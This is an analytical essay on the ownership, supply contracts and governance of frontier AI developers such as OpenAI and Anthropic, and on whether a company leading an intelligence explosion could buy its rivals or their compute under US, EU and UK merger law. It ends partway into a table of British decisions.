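Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and by 2023 had promised about $13 billion in total. It received a share of future profits and the right to use OpenAI's models in its own products, while OpenAI trained and ran those models in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, telling Microsoft only shortly before telling the public. Three days later Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and Greg Brockman, then to any colleagues who wanted to follow. Almost all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Since Microsoft already had the models and the computers, it could have carried on much of OpenAI's work without owning the company. Altman returned as chief executive within five days of his dismissal, and most of the directors who had dismissed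 him left.

Microsoft had no vote in the OpenAI board's decision to fire Sam Altman, but its offer to hire him and OpenAI's employees made the decision very hard to sustain. The offer worked as a threat because the employees supported Altman. If they had backed the board, the same offer and contracts would have given Microsoft far less influence.

The companies renegotiated in October 2025. Microsoft then held about 27 per cent of OpenAI, and it kept the right to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that reach AGI. OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. In exchange, Microsoft gave up its right to be offered OpenAI's new computing contracts before anyone else. New investors have since reduced Microsoft's share, and OpenAI buys compute from several of Microsoft's competitors.

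In an intelligence explosion, Microsoft's licence to use OpenAI's models may matter more than its shares in the company. A shareholder without control has to wait for dividends or sell, but a company licensed to use the leading developer's latest model can apply it to its own research. How much Microsoft could do this depends on the contract terms and on whether OpenAI counts a model it uses only internally as one it has to share.

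### Anthropic and its suppliers

In November 2025 Microsoft, which also relied on OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion, while Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of compute from Microsoft (Business Standard, *Anthropic taps IPO lawyers as it races towards listing ahead of OpenAI*, 2025). Amazon and Google had been investing in Anthropic since 2023. Both sell it compute and offer Claude to their cloud customers.

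Seven suppliers and partners bought $26 billion of shares, as planned, when Anthropic listed in November 2026. Google and Nvidia paid $10 billion each, the chipmaker AMD paid $2.5 billion, and Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an arm of the chip manufacturer TSMC paid the rest. After the listing, Amazon owned 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google owned 13.4 per cent, not counting some extra shares that the banks could sell (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

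The price range that Anthropic first proposed valued the company at up to $1.4 trillion and Amazon's stake at up to $205 billion. Anthropic eventually sold its shares at a higher price. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains on its Anthropic stake in the first quarter of 2026, mostly because new investors had paid a higher price.

Amazon, Google and the seven buyers hold Anthropic shares that carry no vote on general matters. Anthropic's founders and a separate trust choose its directors. Google had acquired all of DeepMind for well under a billion dollars, but in November 2026 it paid $10 billion for less than 1 per cent of Anthropic and got no say in who runs it.

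Part of the money had already been promised. Zinner explains that Google's purchase used up half of the $20 billion it still had to provide, and that AMD's counted towards an earlier promise of $5 billion. Anthropic got $12.5 billion sooner and without having to meet further conditions, but it can draw $12.5 billion less later.

### What the supply contracts add

Suppliers have more influence over Anthropic through contracts than through shares. Seven suppliers will buy $26 billion of its shares, but its spending commitments had grown to $900.9 billion shortly before it listed, according to Infobae's *Siete proveedores de Anthropic comprarán USD 26.000 millones de sus acciones* (2026). About half of that spending falls due by the end of 2030. The commitments are about 35 times the share purchase, though some of the money may go to other kinds of companies.

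Some contracts also make the suppliers lenders. Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes instead of cash as rent for its chips (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Anthropic can never take this credit as cash. The notes normally carry 9 per cent annual interest, which Broadcom adds to the debt every quarter, but notes issued while Anthropic is in breach of certain terms carry 13 per cent. At 9 per cent, a billion dollars of unpaid rent would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Under other contracts, Google and Amazon release money only when Anthropic reaches milestones, such as revenue targets or a certain amount of computing capacity. The public copies leave out the targets.

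If Anthropic's growth stalled and it couldn't pay its suppliers, they could demand better terms, or perhaps more control, in exchange for waiting. An intelligence explosion at Anthropic would probably weaken their bargaining position, because investors would be eager to fund the company. Its suppliers would then have influence mainly because they control the chips, which would be scarce.

Anthropic limits this danger by using several suppliers. The Tribune's *Google, Nvidia, Microsoft among seven firms committing USD 26 billion to Anthropic* (2026) reports that it runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's own chips as well as on graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD. In the spring of 2026 it signed agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity and with Google and Broadcom for another five, according to an announcement published by GIC (2026), Singapore's sovereign wealth fund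 and an investor in Anthropic. But Anthropic can't replace five gigawatts within a few months, so if Amazon or Google withdrew its capacity during a fast takeoff, the other could not fill the gap in time.

GIC notes that Anthropic rents graphics processors from SpaceX in the Colossus data centres that xAI built. SpaceX is therefore helping a direct competitor of its own AI business, evidently because it values the rent more than any advantage xAI would gain if Anthropic had less compute. This could change if data centre owners came to believe that an intelligence explosion was near. Zinner points out that the suppliers' contractual rights are not evidence that any of them has used those rights to pressure Anthropic.

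### Whether the deals concentrated frontier AI

Purchases and licence-and-hire deals have moved researchers and technology from small companies into large ones. Minority stakes have often moved resources the other way, giving independent developers money and chips. Microsoft's investment helped OpenAI to challenge Google. Investments by Google and Amazon helped Anthropic, one of the strongest competitors to Google's Gemini, to overtake OpenAI in revenue.

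OpenAI and Anthropic might have found the money elsewhere. By late 2026 Anthropic clearly could raise most of what it needed from other investors. The suppliers provided a little over a fifth of the nearly $120 billion that investors paid for its shares at the listing, and the public market provided the rest. In 2023 Anthropic had far less revenue to show investors, and few of them could also offer it large amounts of compute. The suppliers' money was probably most important then, but confirming this would require seeing the offers Anthropic turned down.

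Google, Microsoft and Amazon now each have a financial interest in more than one competing developer. TSMC's board has approved up to $500 million each for OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who are Anthropic’s anchor investors?*. An investor in two rivals gains little when one takes customers from the other, so it might prefer that they compete less. OpenAI's steep price cuts in 2026 suggest that shared investors have not prevented competition. They have little power to prevent it without voting rights, although they could favour one developer when they allocate scarce chips.

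Several developers build models, and a smaller number of companies supply most of their compute. It is harder for one developer to take over the others by buying shares, because most of the large outside shareholders have no votes to sell. But a cloud or chip company could use its supply contracts to decide which developer survived an intelligence explosion, without acquiring any of them.

### Whether acquisitions discourage new entrants

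Critics of large technology companies argued in 2023 that these companies' frequent acquisitions create a "kill zone" in which funding a new competitor is unprofitable. Customers hesitate to build on a start-up's product if they expect a large company to absorb it soon. The start-up then has fewer users and less revenue, so investors become less willing to fund the next one. On this view, developers such as DeepMind and Anthropic might have overtaken the large companies if they could have bought compute and data in a more competitive market, instead of selling themselves or large stakes to obtain them.

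The figures available at the time seemed to support this. The number of AI start-ups worldwide receiving their first venture funding rose from about 500 in 2013 to 1,200 in 2018, then fell to 746 in 2021. In the United States it fell from about 500 to 300 between 2018 and 2021, although venture investment overall was booming. The timing fits the theory but doesn't show that acquisitions caused the fall, since investors may have been disappointed by what AI could do before ChatGPT.

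Acquisitions can also encourage people to start companies. Most venture investors hope to sell their shares, and a large company is often the best buyer. Groq's investors received almost three times its last valuation, which might well persuade them to back another chip start-up. But investors may prefer founders who intend to sell, which would create more start-ups without adding lasting competitors to the large companies.

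The number of newly funded AI companies later rose, contrary to the prediction of steady decline. Stanford's AI Index counted 1,812 in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2021, even though large companies kept making deals. ChatGPT had shown that there was money in AI, which attracted far more founders than the fear of being absorbed deterred.

The amounts invested have grown even faster than the number of deals. Nvidia invested $17.5 billion in private companies in the financial year that ended in January 2026, up from $1.5 billion the year before, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026). It invested another $18.6 billion in the next three months, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026).

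Bloomberg notes that critics call some of these deals circular because Nvidia invests in customers who buy its products. If Nvidia's profits fell, some of the new companies could lose an investor and find it harder to attract others. The boom is therefore weaker evidence of healthy competition than it seems from the totals.

Most of the new companies also have no prospect of training a frontier model, so the number of start-ups is a poor measure of entry at the frontier. Google's purchase of DeepMind helped prompt the founding of OpenAI, an important entrant at the frontier. The later entrants that came close to the frontier had unusual sources of money. Amazon and Google backed Anthropic, Musk could draw on his fortune and his other companies for xAI, and a hedge fund backed DeepSeek.

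## Whether a company in the lead could buy its rivals, and would want to

Google bought DeepMind for less than a billion dollars. By late 2026, either of the two leading independent developers would have cost well over a trillion dollars, and only a few companies could consider paying that much.

Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each. Reports valued the company at that price at either $1.1 trillion or $1.5 trillion, depending on which shares were counted. The lower figure covers the shares outstanding, which people already own (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The higher, fully diluted figure also includes shares that employees and others have a right to receive later. A buyer would have to pay for those rights too, so $1.5 trillion is the better guide to the cost of a takeover.

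OpenAI has no stock-market price, but investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026. In the autumn it hoped for $1.4 trillion, but it closed the first $11 billion of its new funding round at $1.25 trillion in early November, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* that it was still looking for the rest of the money in December. The investors who had paid by then bought less than 1 per cent of the company, so $1.25 trillion is only a rough guide to the cost of buying all of it.

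Anthropic's cash and the expected proceeds of its listing would together cover only about 15 per cent of the price of OpenAI, if that price were OpenAI's valuation plus the 30 per cent premium a buyer might offer to persuade its owners to sell. Zinner reports that Anthropic had $131.8 billion at the end of September and expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing. Anthropic also has to pay about $70 billion within a year under contracts it has already signed.

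### Paying with shares

A buyer can instead pay with new shares of its own. Suppose a company worth $5 trillion buys a rival worth $1.3 trillion at a 30 per cent premium. It issues $1.69 trillion in new shares, which brings the total to $6.69 trillion at the old share price, so the rival's former owners hold 25 per cent of the combined company. If investors had first raised the buyer's value to $50 trillion, those owners would hold only 3 per cent.

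Only Apple was worth $5 trillion in early December 2026. The table shows the same calculation for a purchase of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion plus 30 per cent. It doesn't account for any OpenAI shares the buyer already owns.

| Buyer | Buyer's value | Share of the merged company that OpenAI's owners would get |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | $5.0 trillion | 24% |
| Alphabet | $3.5 trillion | 32% |
| Nvidia | $3.4 trillion | 33% |
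| Amazon | $2.8 trillion | 37% |
| SpaceX | about $1.8 trillion | 47% |
| Meta | about $1.6 trillion | 50% |
| Anthropic | about $1.5 trillion | 52% |

The first four values come from Mint's *Google surpasses Nvidia in market cap*. The SpaceX and Meta values are converted from the rupee figures in Jagran Josh's *Top 10 Biggest Companies in the World by Market Cap (December 2026)* (2026). Anthropic's is its fully diluted value in late November.

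Anthropic had more revenue than OpenAI in 2026, yet it would have to give OpenAI's owners more than half of the merged company. In a share swap that large, Anthropic's founders would give up much of their claim on future profits but could lose little of their power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the general vote, and the company could pay for a rival with the same kind of non-voting shares that its suppliers hold.

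### Whether investors would recognise the lead in time

The 3 per cent figure applies only if the leader is worth ten times as much as Apple before it makes an offer. In late November investors were paying about 40 times Anthropic's sales over the previous 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*. At that multiple, a company worth $50 trillion would need sales of $1.25 trillion a year, or about 33 times Anthropic's. Even if Anthropic's sales kept growing 12-fold a year, as they did in early 2026, they would take about 17 months to reach that level.

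In a takeoff that lasts a few months, the leader would therefore have to reach $50 trillion on investors' expectations alone, and those depend on what investors know. Its share price might hardly move if it kept its best model secret. Showing investors what the model can do could help it buy rivals cheaply, but would make it harder to get far ahead in secret. It would also alert rivals and the authorities, and might show competitors how to build something similar, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did.

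Share prices can also move for reasons unrelated to a company's technology. Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion and beat analysts' estimates. But Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Falls Behind Alphabet, Loses $2.3 Trillion In Market Value* reports that by December its market value was about 41 per cent below its October peak of nearly $5.7 trillion, amid turmoil over its chief executive. At its peak, Nvidia could have bought OpenAI in the example above for 22 per cent of the merged company. Two months later, it would have had to give up 33 per cent to pay the same price.

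Anthropic's value moved even faster. It briefly passed $2 trillion on a fully diluted basis on its first day of trading. *Anthropic Shares Sink Below $83 IPO Price* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the shares closed below that price within a week. A leader could therefore become very valuable within days of a convincing demonstration, but lose that value before completing a merger.

The rival's value matters as much as the leader's. If investors saw the breakthrough as good news for AI companies in general and the rival's value also rose tenfold, the leader would again have to give up 25 per cent. This is plausible, because investors often treat AI companies as a group. Anthropic's shares fell during a wider sell-off in technology, and its disappointing listing made investors more cautious about OpenAI.

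But a breakthrough at one developer could also ruin another. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan that depends on recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI). On his reading, the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. If he is right, investors would have good reason to sell Anthropic's shares when a competitor achieved this first, unless they thought Anthropic was only weeks behind. If Anthropic's share price then halved while the leader's rose, a takeover would be very cheap for the leader.

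The rival's owners might still refuse to sell, since a developer that expects to match the leader in three months has little reason to accept last month's price. A leader worth $50 trillion could offer more. Even paying four times the rival's original $1.3 trillion would mean giving up only about 9 per cent of the merged company. Price would then be unlikely to stop the purchase, and the leader's main problem would be completing it before the rival catches up.

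### What the leader would get

The premium in the $5 trillion example is $390 billion, so the buyer's existing shareholders lose money unless the two companies are worth at least that much more together than apart.

The rival's models would add little to what the leader already has. If the rival is three months behind, its best model is about as good as the one the leader had three months ago. The rival may have a few methods that the leader never tried, but these become less valuable as the leader's own AI makes discoveries faster.

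Chips are different, because the leader can run its better software on them. The further ahead the leader is, the more it gains from taking over a rival's chips. Suppose the two companies have equally many chips and the leader's software is 8 times as efficient. For every unit of work the rival does, the leader does 8, so together they do 9. If the leader took over the rival's chips, the total would rise to 16 units, a gain of 78 per cent. If the leader's software were 1.7 times as efficient, the total would rise from 2.7 units to 3.4, a gain of 26 per cent.

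The gain in research speed would be smaller than these figures imply, because the extra AI researchers would duplicate some of the others' work.

The rival's staff are most useful early on, while people still set the direction of research and check the results. A company that suddenly needs twice as many experienced supervisors can find them quickly at a competitor. Once AI does nearly all the research, the main reason to hire them would be to stop the rival from using them.

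The leader could win a rival's customers without buying the rival. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, while the company remains bound by its compute contracts, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. A leader with a much better model could attract most of these customers if it had enough chips to serve them.

Anyone who bought Anthropic would also take on its commitments, including $417 billion in future leases reported by Hoffman, Gold and Goswami in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (2026). In ordinary times this is a serious reason not to buy, because the payments are due even if revenue falls. During an intelligence explosion, the leases might be the most valuable thing Anthropic owned, because they would provide years of scarce compute at prices agreed earlier. A buyer would want to know whether the suppliers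 could cancel them after a takeover.

The leader might also buy a rival just to stop it from catching up. How much time this gains depends on how far behind the next follower is. Suppose three followers are three, four and six months behind. Buying the nearest one extends the leader's lead from three months to four, and buying the nearest two extends it to six. Each purchase makes the remaining followers more important, so the last one could ask for a very high price. Some followers, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI group, belong to companies that are worth more than Anthropic or OpenAI and have no need to sell. A defensive purchase makes most sense when only one follower is close.

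### Buying the chips instead

If the leader only wants chips, it may not need to buy the rival. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson describes how a single company might outgrow the rest of the world. It would first establish a monopoly on frontier AI by automating AI research, pulling ahead for a while, and then buying the vast majority of AI compute to make its lead last. Davidson says it might manage this because its far better demonstrations could attract more investment, and its better algorithms could make each chip more productive for it than for anyone else.

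The leader can outbid its rivals for chips because its software gets more useful work from each one. If it gets 8 times as much, and the extra work is as valuable as the rest, the leader can afford to pay up to 8 times as much rent for a chip. The advantage is smaller if the leader sells the work and the added supply of cheap AI lowers prices.

Renting chips costs far less than buying a developer. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month for compute once all of it was available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. If the leader offered SpaceX twice that rent, three months would cost $18.6 billion, about 1 per cent of the price of buying Anthropic at a 30 per cent premium. The leader would also be taking compute away from Anthropic, which would slow a rival as well as speed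 up the leader's own work.

A very high share price also makes this easier, so a company that could afford a takeover would have less need for one. If it were worth $50 trillion, it could raise $500 billion by selling about 1 per cent of its shares. That is more than 4 times what Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX in total.

Anthropic has already obtained more of a competitor's compute by paying for it. In May 2026 it was due to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month, according to SiliconANGLE, and within six months the agreed amount had more than doubled.

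### What would stop the leader from buying up compute

Developers have already reserved much of the available compute. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. A new bidder would have to persuade Amazon to break that agreement or pay Anthropic to give up its place. Some contracts are easier to end. SpaceX and Anthropic signed one in May that either could end with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm InterCapital. The companies have since changed their agreements, so that term may no longer apply. If it still applies, the leader would wait about three months for the chips, as long as the lag in the earlier examples.

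Newly made chips are easier to buy but arrive slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimated 2.5-fold yearly growth. At that rate, a leader that started with a fifth of the world's AI chips and bought every new one would have 36 per cent after three months, about half after six months and 68 per cent after a year, provided it could find enough data centres and electricity. Even buying every new chip would therefore be too slow to decide a three-month takeoff, though it could decide one that lasted two years.

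Chip companies benefit from having several customers, so they may also refuse to sell everything to one. A very high offer could persuade them, especially if the leader paid partly in its own rapidly rising shares. A chip company such as Nvidia would then profit if the leader won, but it would have helped to eliminate its other customers.

The companies best placed to take compute from a rival are those that already own the chips it rents. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that cloud companies with competing models could favour their own products when they allocate computing capacity, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic also says that many of its competitors have far more money, run their own data centres and design or make their own chips, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports. If Google DeepMind set off an intelligence explosion, Google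 could offer to pay Anthropic to give up the chips it rents from Google, or break the contract and argue about compensation later. A leader without its own data centres, such as Anthropic, would have to persuade a supplier to take chips back from rivals on its behalf.

### Whether rising costs will make developers merge anyway

Some people expect AI developers to merge even if nobody pulls far ahead. In the forum post *AGI companies merging within next 2-3 years inevitable?*, Gietelink Oldenziel argued that a market with about a dozen major developers was unstable. He thought computing power mattered most, because competitors could copy OpenAI's algorithms within 6 to 12 months and large technology companies could easily take whatever smaller ones invented. He thought only two or three major players might be left within two years, and imagined xAI joining Meta, Anthropic joining Google, and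 OpenAI joining Microsoft and Apple. A few years after that, he wrote, the only competitors might be the United States and China.

The people who replied saw several obstacles to this. One person noted that Nvidia seemed to limit how many processors any single competitor could get, so a merged company might receive fewer than its parts had received separately. Another obstacle was that frontier models get cheaper to train over time, so a developer slightly behind the frontier can compete without matching the leader's spending.

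A further reply, on how developers would pay for much larger training systems, estimated that by 2027 to 2029 one system might cost between $200 billion and $1 trillion and need 5 to 35 gigawatts of power. Nobody would approve a $200 billion system without great commercial success, and a company that successful could probably finance the system alone. A less successful company would stop scaling up for a while, so neither company would need to merge.

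The reply described 2027 to 2029 as three to five years away, so the discussion probably dates from about 2024. By December 2026, most of the predicted mergers had not happened. xAI did join a larger company, SpaceX, but both had the same chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic were still independent, and Anthropic's record listing fits the reply's prediction that a successful developer would fund itself.

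OpenAI is a better test of Gietelink Oldenziel's argument, because it has very high costs and trouble raising money. It could still continue alone for some time. If investors deliver all of the $122 billion they promised in March, the money left after its spring and summer losses would cover more than two years of operating losses at the third-quarter rate, though spending on data centres could use it up sooner. If OpenAI then ran short, it could build less or rent out some of its compute before it had to sell the company.

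Rich companies have also helped keep the developers separate. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that Nvidia and SoftBank each committed $30 billion to OpenAI in February, on top of Amazon's $50 billion. Amazon and Nvidia also own shares in Anthropic, and they would lose some influence as suppliers if these two large customers merged.

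### Buying before anyone knows who will lead

A rich company that buys a developer before the explosion starts doesn't have to convince investors that it leads in AI, but it has to guess which developer will matter.

Suppose Alphabet thinks that it and OpenAI each have a 25 per cent chance of setting off the explosion, and that the prize is so large that nothing else matters. If it buys OpenAI, its chance doubles to 50 per cent, but its current shareholders keep only 68 per cent of the merged company. Their expected share of the prize rises from 25 to 34 per cent. If Alphabet's own chance stays at 25 per cent, the purchase is worthwhile as long as OpenAI's is at least about 12 per cent. It is less attractive if the merger slows research or drives good people away just before they are needed.

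Such a purchase looks cheaper the more likely the buyer thinks an intelligence explosion is. If investors believed that Anthropic had a 3 per cent chance of becoming worth $50 trillion soon, that chance alone would justify its $1.5 trillion valuation. They probably think the chance is lower, or expect governments to take most of the gains. A buyer who put the chance at 20 per cent would value Anthropic at $10 trillion and gladly pay a 30 per cent premium. But the buyer's shareholders would have to agree to give up a third or more of their company based on a forecast that most investors don't share.

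The seller also usually knows more than the buyer. A developer has good reason to delay a sale if its AI has just begun to improve itself rapidly, and to seek one if its research has stalled, so a developer that is suddenly willing to sell may be a poor choice. Even a developer's own forecasts are uncertain. Anthropic, for example, tells investors that any training run could fail after weeks or months of work.

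A company that mainly wants to profit from an intelligence explosion can buy small stakes in several developers, as Amazon has done. It doesn't have to pick the winner, and each stake costs far less than a takeover. If Anthropic set off the explosion, Amazon would share in the profits but wouldn't decide what Anthropic did with its AI.

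## Ownership rules and competition law as barriers to a takeover

Nobody can gain control of Anthropic by buying its shares on the stock market. According to Financial Express, the publicly traded shares together carry 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and one special share carries the other 50.1 per cent. A buyer therefore needs the consent of people inside the company, and may also have to satisfy competition authorities in several countries.

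### Who could refuse to sell Anthropic

Anthropic's prospectus divides its shares into five classes. The table uses the description in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, 49.9 per cent of the general vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
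| N | Strategic business partners | None on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

The founders decide by majority how to vote the single Class F share, so any four of the seven can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't agree, its votes are split in proportion to everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). Each founder also has about 1.6 per cent of the total vote through ordinary shares, Financial Express reports, so the seven together hold about 61 per cent. Issuing more shares doesn't reduce the Class F share's 50.1 per cent.

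The Class T share belongs to a trust that Anthropic created in 2023. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company and to know about subjects such as AI safety and national security. They can replace most of the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but the trustees can't dismiss him themselves.

A hostile bidder that bought every Class A share the founders didn't own would still lose any general vote on which the founders were united, and it couldn't replace most of the board. Buying out Amazon and Google wouldn't help either. Their Class N shares generally convert to Class A when an unaffiliated buyer acquires them, but Class A as a whole never gets more than 49.9 per cent of the vote. The prospectus warns that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger or tender offer (a public offer to buy shareholders' shares), according to UA.News'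 *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

The Legal 500 compared seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and found that the first had no founders' share and left control with the trust. The founders' share has no expiry date, but it will disappear once most of the founders have gone. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. At most companies with such a board, a bidder has to win two annual elections to gain a majority, which takes more than a year, but at Anthropic the trust would still choose most of the directors.

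None of this prevents a sale that the insiders want. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where a merger normally needs the approval of the board and a majority of the votes. Four founders and a majority of the directors could therefore sell the company against the wishes of nearly all its other shareholders. The trust could try to stop them by replacing directors, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them.

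Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh its public purpose and the people it affects against shareholders' profits. This duty helps the directors refuse a very high offer, but it could also help them justify accepting a low one if they thought joining the leader would be safer than racing it.

OpenAI's 2018 charter is a precedent for such reasoning. It promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. Amodei wrote most of the charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The promise doesn't bind Anthropic, and nobody knows whether OpenAI would keep it. But developers whose founders believe a race could be catastrophic have a reason to merge that ordinary companies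 lack.

A seller might try to preserve its safeguards by writing them into the deal. Fortune (2026) reports an analysis by Fried and Reiter, who compare OpenAI's and Anthropic's guardians with the independent directors of the ice cream company Ben & Jerry's. Those directors wanted to stop sales in Israeli-controlled territories, but Unilever, the company's owner, overrode them in 2022 by giving an Israeli licensee permanent rights to sell there. Anthropic's trust has much more power than that board because it chooses most of the company's directors. But after a takeover, it might have only a contract with the new owner, as DeepMind's ethics board did.

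### OpenAI and the companies that founders control

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI. After the company's restructuring in October 2025 the Foundation held only about 26 per cent of the shares, but it could appoint and remove all the directors of the business. A bidder who bought all the other shares, including Microsoft's, would still not control the company.

In February 2025, Elon Musk, who already ran xAI, tried to buy control of OpenAI from its non-profit. He and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the non-profit's assets. OpenAI's board rejected the offer within days, and money wasn't the main obstacle. This is the closest the owner of one frontier developer has come to a hostile takeover of another.

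An agreed sale of OpenAI would need the support of the Foundation's directors, most of whom also sit on the board of the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the Foundation as a charity and could go to court if they thought it was giving up its mission or selling too cheaply. Anthropic has no such outside supervisor.

OpenAI's directors can also come under pressure from people who have no vote. Investors and staff made the board take Sam Altman back in 2023, and they might push for a sale if a leading company offered a high enough price. TIME reports that during that dispute Anthropic's lawyer, Brian Israel, told worried customers and investors that nothing similar could happen at Anthropic. Anthropic's trustees have less to lose financially than its staff, but the company depends on its researchers as much as OpenAI does.

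The other large American developers are also hard to buy against their will. Mark Zuckerberg has more than half of the votes at Meta with less than 15 per cent of the shares (Weinberg and Pau, 2026, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together have about half of the votes at Alphabet. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Musk, whereas Anthropic's arrangement spreads it among seven people.

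Such control protects a company from being bought, but it also makes the company more dangerous as a buyer. American stock exchanges normally require a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20 per cent or more of its existing ones. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg can win that vote alone. Ordinary shareholders couldn't stop him from giving up a large part of their company to buy a rival, even if they thought the forecast of an intelligence explosion was nonsense. They could sue, as investors did in October 2026 over changes that protect his control, but a lawsuit takes longer than a vote.

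### What American merger law forbids

If the insiders agree to a sale, the next obstacle is section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which forbids a company from buying shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". Because of the word "may", the government only has to show a reasonable probability of harm to competition and doesn't have to prove that prices will rise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department both enforce section 7, and either normally has to persuade a judge before it can stop a deal.

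Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, regulators measure concentration by squaring each seller's percentage of the market and adding up the squares. A merger is presumed illegal if it raises the total by more than 100 points and either brings the total above 1,800 or gives the merged company more than 30 per cent of the market. Anthropic and OpenAI had 40 and 27 per cent of enterprise spending on language models in 2025, so a merger of the two would have raised the total by 2,160 points, to more than 4,400. The companies could have tried to rebut the presumption, but from a very weak position.

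A leader in an intelligence explosion might look harmless by this measure. Suppose it kept its best model for its own research and had only 1 per cent of the market. Buying a rival with 40 per cent would raise the total by 80 points, too little to trigger the presumption. The authorities could still sue, but they would have to show that the leader was about to become an important competitor. They would need evidence of what its unreleased model could do, and the company would hold most of that evidence.

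American law also doesn't forbid a monopoly that a company wins by having a better product. A leader that took all its rivals' customers without buying them would break the law only if it excluded competitors unfairly, for example with exclusive contracts.

### Deals that authorities may hear about too late

Authorities can stop a deal before it closes only if they know about it. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of most acquisitions above a certain size ($133.9 million in 2026) and wait before closing.

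The duty to notify covers acquisitions of voting shares, of assets and of control over unincorporated businesses. Hiring people doesn't count as acquiring assets, and neither, normally, does taking a non-exclusive licence, because the seller can still use the technology and license it to others. A buyer can therefore get most of what it wants by licensing a developer's technology and hiring its staff, without having to notify. Shares that carry no vote in the election of directors are also exempt, which helps to explain why a supplier can invest billions in a developer without a waiting period.

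Even years later, the government can use section 7 of the Clayton Act to challenge a deal that was exempt from notification. But by then the staff have moved, and a court can't order engineers to return to their old employer the way it can order a company to sell a factory.

In 2025 the FTC introduced a much longer notification form, which asked companies to explain where their businesses overlapped and how they supplied each other. The FTC estimated that it would add an average of 68 hours to each filing. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued, and in February 2026 a federal judge in Texas vacated the new rules, finding that the FTC hadn't shown that their benefits justified the cost. The older form soon came back into use, so the authorities start with less information about deals such as a cloud company's purchase of a developer that rents its chips. The ruling changed little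 for licence-and-hire deals, because the longer form, like the older one, applied only to deals that companies had to notify.

Both American authorities have nevertheless become more interested in these deals. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that his agency would look at whether companies were using them to avoid review. The Justice Department's investigation of Nvidia's deal with Groq raises the same issue. If a court decided that licensing a company's technology and hiring its engineers amounted to acquiring a business, the most convenient way to avoid notification would become much riskier. An investigation that ended without a case would encourage more such deals.

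In 2024 the European Commission considered Microsoft's deal with Inflection a merger in substance, because Microsoft took on nearly everything Inflection needed to compete. Inflection earned too little in Europe for the Commission to review the deal on its own authority, so seven member states asked it to. That September, the EU's highest court ruled in another case that the Commission couldn't accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. The seven states then withdrew their requests.

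In 2026 the Commission published draft merger guidelines to replace those from 2004 and 2008. When it began the revision, it asked how much weight to give to innovation, resilience and the benefits of scale. AI developers could defend a merger on these grounds by arguing that only a larger company can afford to compete at the frontier. The guidelines affect how the Commission judges a deal, but not which deals it can review, so they can't close the gap that the Inflection case exposed.

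### British decisions and the Google search case

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has examined more partnerships between large technology companies and AI developers than any other authority. British law lets it review a deal that gives a buyer "material influence" over a company's policy, which a buyer can have with far less than half of the votes.

| Partnership | Date of decision | Outcome |
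|---|---|---|
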